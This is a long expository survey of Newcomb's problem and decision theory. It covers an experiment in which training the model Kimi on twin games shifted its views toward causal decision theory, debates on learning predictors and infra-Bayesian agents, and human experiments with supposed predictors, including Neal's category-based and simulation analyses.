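In any mixed group, defecting scores 1.13 points more than cooperating, so training favors defecting even as the group average falls. A copy resembles a policy-reading predictor because it has the same probability of cooperating but has no information about which act the other response will contain. Random variation between responses serves as exploration that no copy can predict. Value-based learners decline in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

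The experimenters trained Kimi on 32 prompts for 70 steps, until its behavior converged. In one example, two market vendors run by the same model decide whether to hold or slash their prices. The training also changed Kimi's opinions. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory. On 130 questions from the 2024 set, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but it agreed 18 times out of 20 afterward.

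The post warns that the experimenters designed the setup to produce the effect with few resources, and that the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker and noisier in realistic training with many agents. It also suggests that developers might easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built from large pretrained models consistently converged to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Each agent plans with a model that predicts both its own future actions and what it will observe. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents infer from records of past play how similar their partner is. While planning, an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. Kimi's training rule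 gave no credit for that evidence, because it graded each response against copies that had already chosen.

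## 2019 to 2026: learning predictors and worst-case learners

The grades in the Kimi experiment did not account for later rounds. A predictor that meets the same agent many times may learn from the agent's choices, in which case each choice causally affects later predictions. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski debated whether this is enough to make a learning agent one-box.

In the forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Finnveden (2019) warned that knowing the right answer to Newcomb's problem and similar toy cases is only the beginning of a decision theory. Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied in the comments that the field had gone wrong by treating learning and deciding as separate problems. Real agents have to learn everything they know, including how the predictor behaves. Kosoy wrote that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement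 learner will come to one-box because one-boxing brings the money. The learner will come to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there.

The word "any" made Kosoy's claim too strong. Two years later, Bell and colleagues proved that a large class of learners, if they keep exploring, cannot settle on one-boxing against a predictor that reads their policy. Kosoy's claim does hold for a predictor that foresees each act, including exploratory ones. Demski agreed that learning and deciding belong together, but asked about a repeated version of "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor is much slower than the agent.

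### What the predictor learns from

Kosoy answered that the agent's behavior depends on where the forecasts come from. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent converges to one-boxing. A slow predictor is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent can work out that one-boxing for long enough will fill the box. If the predictor only analyzes the agent's source code, the agent converges to two-boxing, because nothing it does changes the forecast.

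A simple learning predictor shows how the first case works. Suppose it keeps an estimate P of the probability that the agent will one-box, and fills the box with probability P. After each round it moves P a fraction λ of the way toward 1 if the agent one-boxed, and toward 0 if the agent two-boxed. Compared with one-boxing, two-boxing gains $1 at once. It also lowers the chance of a full box by λ in the next round, by λ(1 − λ) in the round after that, and so on. These reductions add up to 1, so a single act of two-boxing costs $10 in later rounds. If the agent multiplies the value of each later round by a further discount factor γ, one-boxing is better when

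10λγ / (1 − γ(1 − λ)) > 1, or γ > 1/(1 + 9λ).

A predictor that always predicts the agent will repeat its last act has λ = 1, and any γ above 0.1 is enough. With λ = 0.01, γ must exceed about 0.917.

An agent that maximizes only the present round (γ = 0) two-boxes against every predictor of this kind. Its choice cannot change what is already in the box, but the predictor learns that the agent two-boxes. After several hundred rounds, the agent gets little more than $1 per round, while a patient agent gets about $10.

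The agent also has to connect the loss with its cause. With λ = 0.01, the round after the agent tries two-boxing pays only ten cents less on average, and the rest of the $10 loss is spread over hundreds of rounds. A learner that credits each act only with the reward that immediately follows will count the extra dollar but miss almost all of the loss. Kosoy's agent avoids this mistake because one of its hypotheses describes how the predictor learns.

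The agent has a fairly ordinary reason to one-box here, which is to build a reputation, as a shopkeeper does by giving honest change. Its earlier choices cause the later boxes to be full, so CDT recommends one-boxing too. The result doesn't settle what to do when there is only one round.

Kosoy was not troubled by the other case, in which the agent two-boxes against a predictor that reads only the agent's source code, and doubted that this problem was fair. As a half-serious example, Kosoy had once proposed a "predictor" that was a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. An agent has no reason to cooperate with such a program. Demski accepted that a predictor can be too weak to matter, but thought that many slow predictors would still be good enough that the agent should not two-box against them.

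### Impatience, first rounds and last rounds

Demski first objected that if the agent discounts steeply and meets the predictor so rarely that the next encounter hardly counts, it will two-box each time, although it would like to be an agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy replied that it should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. If it could make a commitment that the predictor can see, it would take both boxes now and commit to one-boxing next time. Demski had worried that an agent might bind itself to something foolish before it had learned much, so Kosoy added that such commitments have to expire after a finite time.

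Demski did not think impatience explained the whole loss. Suppose the agent and the predictor both have time to think before the first round. The predictor has the agent's source code and has learned from similar problems, so it is likely to be right even the first time. In the running example, an agent that was going to one-box would then get $10 instead of $1 in that round. Since either amount would arrive on the same day, the agent would prefer the $10 at any discount rate.

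Kosoy had two replies. First, an agent with far more computing power than the predictor can work out the forecast and do the opposite, so it makes little sense to assume that the predictor will be right. Second, the agent needs some way to find out that predictors predict first rounds accurately. If it does so by meeting many predictors, one after another, it will again learn a model in which one-boxing causes a full box.

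Demski answered the first reply by pointing out that the agent gains nothing by defying the forecast, so the predictor has no reason to expect defiance. The second reply is stronger, but it works only if the predictors foresee the agent's random deviations as well as its usual choices. If they read its source code but miss those deviations, the agent's record of first rounds will show that two-boxing pays $1 more.

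In the last round, an agent that knows it will never face such a problem again has no reputation to protect and will two-box, and even a fairly weak predictor may anticipate this. Demski noted that the loss then tends to spread backward. If the box will be empty in the last round whatever happens, one-boxing in the second-to-last round earns nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This happens only if the predictor takes the agent's incentives into account. A predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last act does not foresee the switch to two-boxing, so a patient agent does best to one-box in every round but the last, when it two-boxes and gets $11.

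Demski proposed that the agent should be able to decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow it. The agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practicing on smaller versions of the problem. It would try to maximize its score on each practice problem without considering later ones, and might still discover that deciding early leads to higher scores. If it discovered this too late, it would probably have to two-box.

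Kosoy then described how an agent could learn such restraint. In this model the predictor sees the agent's internal state at the start of each round and tries to simulate what the agent will do. It succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation for it to simulate, in which case it might, for example, predict two-boxing by default. The agent can learn that if it runs no such programs and takes one box, the box will be full. Under that hypothesis it can count on $10, and if it can't exploit the predictor, it can't count on more under any other hypothesis. So the agent takes one box and doesn't use the computing power that would have made it unpredictable. It may also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each of the agent's internal states. But this hypothesis doesn't specify which state the agent will be in, so the agent can count on only $1 under it.

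In Kosoy's model, the agent's way of thinking affects the forecast in every round, and the agent can discover this by trying different ways of thinking. The model therefore drops the assumption that the predictor only analyzes source code once.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives a definite probability for everything the agent might observe. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why this approach fails when the environment contains a predictor that models the agent. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require that one of the agent's hypotheses describe the environment correctly, a condition known as the "grain of truth", but no hypothesis that fits inside the agent can fully describe such a predictor.

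Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One hypothesis might only restrict the probability of some event to between 0.3 and 0.45. Another might fix every second digit in an endless sequence and leave the other digits open. The agent still gives ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses and learns which ones hold. Within each hypothesis, it judges a policy by the worst distribution in the set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls whatever picks that worst case "Murphy".

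The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. If a hypothesis is true and learnable, a patient agent will in the long run earn at least what the best policy guarantees under that hypothesis.

Kosoy illustrated the approach in 2019 with XOR blackmail. LICDT, the causal learner with a logical inductor, learns to pay the blackmailer, but an agent using the approach refuses. On one hypothesis, the disaster, which causes a loss of 2 units, has a 1% chance whatever the agent does and whether or not the blackmailer's letter comes. Refusing to pay then guarantees an average loss of no more than 0.02. On another hypothesis, paying prevents the disaster. The agent's experience never contradicts this, because the blackmailer sends a letter to a payer only when there is no disaster. But the second hypothesis doesn't specify how often a letter comes, so disaster could strike in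 every round with no letter ever sent, and the agent can't guarantee a loss below 2. It therefore acts on the first hypothesis, which guarantees a smaller loss.

Demski worried that an agent of this kind might never settle on one choice against a slow predictor. While it two-boxed, it would be drawn to the hypothesis that it controls the forecast, which implies that one-boxing would earn $10. While it one-boxed, it would be drawn to the hypothesis that it does not control the forecast, which implies that two-boxing would earn $11.

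### Making false forecasts impossible

For Newcomb's problem, the agent needs a hypothesis that leaves the forecast open but still connects it with the agent's policy. Diffractor and Kosoy first did this with what they called the Nirvana trick. The set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against the expected policy, it receives an infinite reward. A good predictor never lets this happen, so the agent's experience cannot refute the hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, a 2022 forum post, works through the calculation with $1 and $100. In the running example it gives:

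| Agent's policy | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $10 | Infinite | $10 |
| Two-boxing | Infinite | $1 | $1 |

Murphy always avoids the infinite rewards, which leaves only correct forecasts. The agent compares $10 with $1 and takes one box.

A reader of the post objected that this is just EDT that assigns zero probability to wrong forecasts, disguised by the infinite rewards. The respondent agreed for Newcomb's problem. The two theories differ in counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent refuses to pay once it has seen the coin, while an infra-Bayesian agent sticks to the policy that was best beforehand. So one-boxing follows from the hypothesis's assumption about the predictor, and the worst-case rule is a way to build that assumption into an agent that learns.

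Later versions do not use infinity. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* treats an act that contradicts the forecast as a logical contradiction that ends the hypothetical world. The post concludes that a learner with this hypothesis must converge to one-boxing to have low regret in the repeated problem.

"Regret" means something different here than it does for the no-regret learners that end up two-boxing. Those learners hold the forecasts fixed, so against a perfect predictor a constant one-boxer has a regret of $1 a round and a constant two-boxer has none. An infra-Bayesian learner compares what its policy guarantees with what the best policy guarantees and lets the forecast change with the policy, so the two-boxer has a regret of $9 and the one-boxer has none.

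The Nirvana trick fails if the agent may randomize. Suppose it tosses a coin between one-boxing and two-boxing. Whichever act the predictor expects, the agent has a 50% chance of doing the other and receiving an infinite reward, so the coin toss appears infinitely good even in the worst case. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomize has to use a random number generator in its environment, and it isn't allowed to assume that the generator is fair or that the predictor can't read it. An agent that explores unpredictably does assume that the predictor can't read its randomness.

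### Conditions on the predictor

The predictor does not have to be perfect. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a companion post from 2020, proves that the method finds the best policy for any single environment that responds to the policy, provided that changes to the agent's behavior in the distant future make little difference now. The post explicitly includes noisy predictors. For a predictor with 0.9 accuracy, the hypothesis would still contain one environment for each policy. The box would be full with probability 0.9 in the environment for one-boxers and 0.1 in the environment for two-boxers. The contradiction arises when the agent departs from the policy assigned to it, whereas the predictor's mistakes are chance outcomes within the environment. One-boxing is then worth $9 on average and two-boxing $2.

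Outcomes must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising, a condition Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. Otherwise, the agent might have no chance to disprove a false assumption about it. The standard problem meets this condition because the agent always chooses and so always tests the forecast. The version with two transparent boxes fails it when the predictor is perfect and fills the large box only for agents that would take one box on seeing it full. Murphy can leave the large box empty on the assumption that the agent would take both boxes if it were full. The agent then never sees a full box, so it cannot disprove the assumption.

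Here an imperfect predictor is better for the agent than a perfect one. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the large box 1% of the time when it predicts that the agent will take both. An agent that takes one box whenever it sees the large box full will eventually contradict the false assumption that it would take both. The chance of seeing no full box in 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Over enough rounds, Murphy can no longer gain by assuming the worst, and the agent's best policy is to take one box when the large box is full.

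In the AXRP interview, Kosoy suggested that the agent could get the same result by adding noise to its acts, as learners often do to explore. The predictor has to forecast the act the agent intends before chance decides whether the agent carries it out, so there is always some chance that a false forecast will be exposed. Kosoy found the idea workable but "a little hacky", with no deep justification.

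Finally, the right hypothesis has to be among those the agent starts with. According to AXRP's interview with Kosoy, an agent that has it will converge to the best policy in any repeated problem that meets the pseudocausality condition. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its own discussion of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because it gives the agent the correct hypothesis from the start. The post says a much more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad range of hypotheses would learn the right one from repeated encounters.

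Kosoy had expected policy-reading predictors, which respond to the agent's probability of making each choice, to be especially hard to learn about. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy wrote that a hypothesis could describe such a predictor, but it would be fairly complex and difficult for the agent to learn from experience.

### An implementation in 2026

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with the running example's amounts and the noisy policy-reading predictor described earlier, which predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

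The agent considers a list of policies, each with its own value of p. For each one it calculates the expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible, and it then draws its act from the best policy. Here the average reward is

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The best policy is therefore to always two-box below the familiar threshold of α = 0.55 and to always one-box above it. At the threshold, every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy tested and earned that policy's reward.

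This agent did not learn to one-box, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting the forecast with the policy. They state that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The test shows that the agent chooses correctly between policies when it already knows what each will earn. The worst-case rule does not affect the result, because an agent that knows its environment exactly has only one case to consider, so the worst case is the expected reward. Any program that maximized the formula above over p would do equally well.

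The rule would matter if the agent did not know α. Suppose it has no basis for assigning probabilities to different accuracies, and knows only that α lies within some range. Two-boxers do worst when the predictor is accurate, and one-boxers do worst when it is not. The formula gives these guarantees:

| Policy | Worst case if α is between 0.5 and 1 | Worst case if α is between 0.6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
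| Always two-box | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| One-box with probability 0.5 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Always one-box | $5.00 | $6.00 |

If the predictor's accuracy α could be as low as 0.5, the agent gets its best guarantee by tossing a fair coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing. It would always one-box only if it could rule out accuracies below 0.55. An agent with a uniform prior over accuracies from 0.5 to 1 would expect an accuracy of 0.75 and one-box from the first round.

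The cautious agent could also get stuck at p = 0.5. The predictor then predicts one-boxing half the time whatever its accuracy α, so the contents of the box carry no information about α. The agent would keep tossing its coin and earning $5.50 on average, even if the predictor were perfect and one-boxing would bring $10.

Aryal and colleagues tested learning in a different problem, in which the agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which paid more often. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent that wrongly put the share of risky worlds at 1% had a rate of 65%, while one that knew the true share did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall from the best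 policy of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. No predictor responded to the agent's policy in these tests.

Estimating the predictor's accuracy α would be easy for an agent that already knew the predictor's rule and was willing to one-box. An agent that always one-boxes finds the box full with probability α, so 90 full boxes in 100 rounds would put α at about 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. Discovering the rule itself would be much harder. At any fixed probability p of one-boxing, the box is full equally often for both acts, just as it would be if the predictor ignored the agent. To tell the difference, the agent has to change p and see whether the box is full more or less often.

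## 1992 to 2026: how a fallible predictor of people could work

The chooser in Nozick's problem is a person, and several researchers have since given people versions of it. None had a working predictor, so they described an imaginary one or invented a track record. Their results show how people respond to a supposed forecast, but not whether anyone could forecast such choices well enough to create a real Newcomb problem.

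### People facing an invented predictor

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an early experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). In Neal's description of the design, forty participants answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analyzed their answers to predict their choice in one last problem, with 20 points in one box and either 250 points or nothing in the other. According to the instructions, 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers. At those rates, one-boxing averages 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. Sixty-five percent of participants took one box.

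The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the two psychologists chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people. Only 14 participants two-boxed, so the 71% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Still, with these prizes EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 54%, so even a weaker rule might have been good enough for a real Newcomb problem.

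Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the box without believing that it does. The philosopher Arif Ahmed suspected that the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. They would have known those inclinations, so by the tickle defense they should have two-boxed even under EDT. Neal sees little reason to think the participants believed the program had detected their inclinations. He is more concerned that the stakes were only about a dollar and that participants may have given the question little thought.

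The wording of the problem seems to greatly affect which choice people make. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites earlier findings that 483 of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1974 favored one-boxing, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment. It also reports two new experiments with hypothetical prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. In one, 84 of 99 people one-boxed, but in the other, 61 of 92 two-boxed, even though the predictor had supposedly made 2 million forecasts without an error.

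The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers its information before the participant arrives. It also asked about all four possible payoffs, whereas the first asked only about the two in which the forecast is correct. The researchers think the extra questions mattered more, because Shafir and Tversky's instructions had also described a forecast based on earlier information and most of their participants still one-boxed. The cause remains uncertain because the two experiments also recruited from different websites, and each excluded about 71% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

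Most two-boxers in these experiments did not reason as defenders of CDT do. A causal decision theorist can two-box and still hope to learn that they one-boxed, because that would be evidence that the opaque box contains the prize. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment said they would rather learn that they had two-boxed.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used real money and a supposed AI predictor. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $3 or nothing. Participants received no information about the AI's accuracy. In some conditions, a random device filled the opaque box instead. A third study used everyday stories, such as one in which a job candidate decides whether to attend another interview after the employer has already predicted the decision.

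| Study | Participants | One-boxing with an AI predictor | One-boxing in the comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, real money | 200 | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| December 2025 to January 2026, real money | 601 | 45%, or 42% after a chat with the AI | 15.3% with a random generator |
| March 2026, everyday stories | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no predictor, 36.6% with a human expert |

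In the two studies with real money, the AI increased the odds of one-boxing by a factor of 3.39. Expected payoffs do not explain this well. With these prizes, one-boxing is the better choice under EDT only if the predictor is more than two-thirds accurate, and participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some one-boxers gave reasons that fit neither EDT nor CDT. They expected the AI to predict two-boxing and decided to do the opposite. If they were right about the prediction, they would have won nothing, because the box would have been empty.

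Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced average earnings by 10.7% if the AI always forecast one-boxing and by 42.9% if it always forecast two-boxing. Both figures assume that the forecast doesn't depend on the participant, which fits this experiment because the AI made no real predictions. Against a predictor that was right 80% of the time, one-boxers would have averaged $2.40 and two-boxers $1.60.

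A fourth study gave 201 people five rounds, with feedback after each. For half of them the AI always forecast two-boxing, so one-boxers got nothing, and the share of one-boxers fell to 30.6% by the last round. For the other half the AI always forecast one-boxing, and the share of one-boxers stayed about the same even though two-boxing paid $4 and one-boxing $3. Anyone in this group who one-boxed every time saw five correct forecasts and never found out what two-boxing would have paid. Across both groups, the share of correct forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed its forecasts. A predictor with no skill can therefore build a modest track record because people adapt to it.

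### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal's August 2026 paper describes how someone could use present-day technology to build a predictor with real skill. Most habits are more common in some groups than in others, and Neal expects the same of one-boxing. The predictor therefore sorts participants into categories and estimates how many people in each would one-box. For example, it might form 16 categories from four yes-or-no facts: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³.

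The predictor can't get reliable estimates by asking people what they would do, because hypothetical answers often differ from real choices. Instead it must stage fake Newcomb problems and convince people that it already has a certain accuracy, say 80%. If it could predict their choices with only 70% accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower claim, until it can predict as accurately as it claims. Neal concedes that this would take ample funds and "flexible ethical principles". The procedure could also fail if every lower claim made people still harder to predict. He thinks this unlikely, because people who trust the predictor less may two-box more often but need not become less predictable.

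In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. In a group of 1,000 people there would be:

| Category | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). Neal requires equal accuracy for both, so the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for some people in the larger category, whom it picks at random. Let a be the fraction it picks. It still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category. The two accuracies are equal when

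(110 + 40a)/150 = 760(1 − a)/850,

which gives a ≈ 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770. This is the highest equal accuracy the two categories allow, and it is well above the threshold of 0.55 in the running example.

### What participants know about their category

The accuracy of 0.770 applies to a participant who doesn't know which category they are in. A participant who knows their category and how the predictor treats it can work out the chance of a full box before choosing:

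| What the participant knows | Chance of a full box if they one-box | Chance if they two-box | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not their category | 0.770 | 0.230 | $7.70 | $3.30 |
| They are in the larger category | 0.139 | 0.139 | $1.39 | $2.39 |
| They are in the smaller category | 1 | 1 | $10 | $11 |

For someone who knows their category, the choice is no longer evidence about the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. Neal does not count this as a Newcomb problem, because the predictor must be equally reliable for either choice given everything the participant knows. He criticizes a 2019 story by Viger, Hefer and Viger for this reason. In it, a philosophy student two-boxes and finds the box empty. The predictor had asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and her classmates had just scoffed at a contestant who one-boxed, so she could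 have worked out that her box was empty.

If a participant knows their category but not how the predictor treats it, their own choice is some evidence about what similar people do, and therefore about the forecast. Neal proves that the predictor's overall accuracy applies exactly to such a participant if the categories are of equal size and the participant has the same expectations about each. With unequal categories, it applies only roughly. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate and a participant has no idea how common one-boxing is in either of two categories. They should put the chance of a correct forecast at 0.631 if their category contains 20% of the population, and at 0.717 if it contains the other 80%.

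Firm expectations about the categories can change what EDT recommends. In one of Neal's cases, a participant in the smaller category expects two-boxing to be common, especially in the larger one. The predictor therefore probably treats the smaller category as the one-boxers. This participant should put the chance of a full box at 0.769 if they one-box and 0.713 if they two-box. In the running example, one-boxing is then worth $7.69 and two-boxing $8.13, so EDT recommends two-boxing. With Nozick's much larger second prize, EDT would still recommend one-boxing.

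Participants also know things about themselves that the predictor does not. In another of Neal's calculations, where the predictor is again 70% accurate, a participant with a private trait that 20% of people share should expect a correct forecast with probability 0.562. This is barely enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing in the running example. Neal suggests that a predictor could reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by using categories that people know little about, such as gene variants.

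Neal's predictor does not have a fixed accuracy, even when participants don't know their category, because it cannot predict a coin toss. If a few participants chose by tossing a coin, their choices would be unrelated to their category, so 31.1% of them would find a full box whichever way the coin landed. One-boxing would then average $3.11 and two-boxing $4.11. An agent that judges acts by random trials, as LICDT does, would therefore two-box, but an agent that looked at what ordinary participants earned would see an average of $7.70 for one-boxing and $3.30 for two-boxing.

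### Neal's case for two-boxing and Ahmed's reply

Neal argues that people should two-box against this predictor even if they don't know their category. One-boxers are richer on average only because most of them come from the smaller category, where every box is full. Within each category, two-boxers average $1 more.

Neal compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard problem in decision theory in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to give it up, although smoking is evidence of having the lesion. EDT can agree, using the tickle defense, because smokers can already feel the desire that the lesion produces. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone has the same desire to smoke, and the lesion influences which decision theory people follow. Ahmed has called this kind of lesion absurd. He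 argues that a lesion that promotes smoking would also affect people who have never heard of the link with cancer, and for them EDT and CDT agree. Neal answers that one can just as easily imagine a world where everyone knows about the link.

Neal's next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. Suppose that either 80% or 20% of adults in Toronto would one-box, and that participants consider both equally likely. The predictor knows which is true and fills every box if one-boxers are in the majority. A typical Torontonian who one-boxes should be 80% confident that the boxes are full. The expected payoff is $8 for one-boxing and $3 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Yet whether the boxes are full or empty, two-boxers in the city get $1 more than one-boxers. One-boxers have the higher expected payoff only because they are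 more likely to live in a Toronto with full boxes.

The last step returns to the ordinary problem with many categories. Neal thinks that if people knew what linked their choice to the forecast, they would clearly see that they should two-box. Since this holds for every possible link, they should also two-box when they don't know which link is real. Neal thinks many people disagree because the links are so numerous and obscure. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might rely on church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and nobody could say which was connected with one-boxing or why.

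The philosopher John Pollock had made a similar argument in 2010. He supposed that the predictor relied on a gene and that participants could pay $500 for a genetic test before choosing. They should two-box whatever the test showed, so Pollock concluded that they should two-box without paying for it.

Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem people face. Their choice is a sign of what the box contains only before the test, so one-boxing can be rational before it and two-boxing after it. In his view, anyone who assumes that this change is irrelevant has already assumed that EDT is wrong.

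Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it means an EDT agent should sometimes refuse free information. Suppose half the boxes are full and the predictor is 90% accurate. An agent that takes a free test will two-box whatever it learns, which earns $6 on average. An agent that declines the test and one-boxes can expect $9. Defenders of EDT can accept this result, much as defenders of one-boxing accept that an agent may do better if it doesn't calculate the forecast. Neal's argument will not persuade everyone, because its final step relies on the dominance reasoning that Ahmed rejects.

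### An agent that may be the simulation

Neal doubts that categories could give an accuracy as high as 0.9999. The more details a predictor uses, the less data it has on people who share all of them. A decision might also depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to scan the participant's brain and simulate both their thoughts and the room where they deliberate.

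If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, as Neal assumes, participants could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. Neal (2006) had already raised this possibility in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, as had Scott Aaronson.

In this situation CDT recommends one-boxing. If the participant is real, one-boxing costs $1 in the running example. If the participant is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $10 in the real box. With even odds, one-boxing gains

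½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50.

With Nozick's prizes and even odds of being the simulation, the gain is $499,500. CDT also recommends one-boxing at lower odds, as long as the chance of being the simulation is greater than 1 in 11 in the running example, or 1 in 1,001 with Nozick's prizes.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, with an advantage of $9 times the predictor's accuracy. That is about twice the CDT figure when the accuracy is close to 1, because CDT counts the effect of only one of the two choosers. If both choosers one-box instead of two-boxing, the real person gains $9.

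The argument depends on the simulation caring about the real person. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from filling a box it could never open. Participants who assumed this would decide as if they were real, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing. Neal finds such indifference hard to imagine in someone who may be the real person. He also concedes that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem, because the participant cannot be sure that the real box has already been filled.

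If Neal is right, one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor does not support EDT, because CDT also recommends it. Nozick's insistence on near certainty would also have a new basis, because a nearly perfect record would suggest that the predictor runs simulations, whereas a modest one could come from statistics about groups.

Such simulations of people may be impossible, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain's physical state, but simulating a program that runs on an ordinary digital computer would be easy. Neal leaves open whether the right choice is the same for a program as for a person, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of the program would be two conscious beings or one.

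### Several unreliable simulations

If simulations sometimes differ from the real person, a predictor can run several and forecast the majority choice. Randomizing can then be the best policy. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, and the real participant and all three simulations each one-box independently with probability p. The box is full if at least two simulations one-box, which has probability

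q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The average payoff is 10q + (1 − p) dollars. Its slope is 60p(1 − p) − 1, so the payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.983. The average there is about $10.01, slightly more than constant one-boxing earns. With Nozick's prizes the best p is about 0.99983, which yields eight cents more than constant one-boxing.

Randomizing helps because a single two-boxing simulation can't change a majority of three. If each simulation two-boxes with a small probability d, the chance of an empty box is only about 3d², while the real participant gains $1 with probability d, so the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when d is small enough. With one simulation, the chance of an empty box is d, so the expected loss is ten times the expected gain and constant one-boxing is best. The advantage also disappears if all the simulations must make the same choice, because whenever one two-boxes, all three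 do.

A participant who thinks causally can arrive at the same probability. There are three simulations and one real person, so the participant has a one in four chance of being real. A simulation's choice affects the forecast only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $10 − ¼ × $1.

At p ≈ 0.983 this is zero, so the participant has no reason to regret either result of the randomization. Two-boxing would be better if p were slightly higher, and one-boxing would be better if it were slightly lower.

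The formula also gives zero at p ≈ 0.017, which earns only about $0.99. At p = 0 it is negative, because a single copy that one-boxed would be outvoted. A participant who expects every copy to two-box will therefore do the same and get $1. All three policies are ratifiable, so causal reasoning alone does not lead to the best one.

### When self-locating beliefs lead CDT to the best policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this approach extends. They call a policy ex ante optimal if an agent would do best by committing to it beforehand. They ask whether CDT can arrive at that policy if the agent has suitable self-locating beliefs, beliefs about whether it is the real agent or one of its simulations.

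They begin with a predictor that is 75% accurate, which can be pictured as tossing a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation does. An agent facing the boxes must then estimate the probability that it is the simulation. The Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice without remembering the other time, raises the same difficulty. "Halfers" give tails a probability of ½ and split it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the chance of being the simulation is ¼. "Thirders" count the real agent on heads, the real agent on tails and the simulation as equally likely, so the chance is ⅓. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

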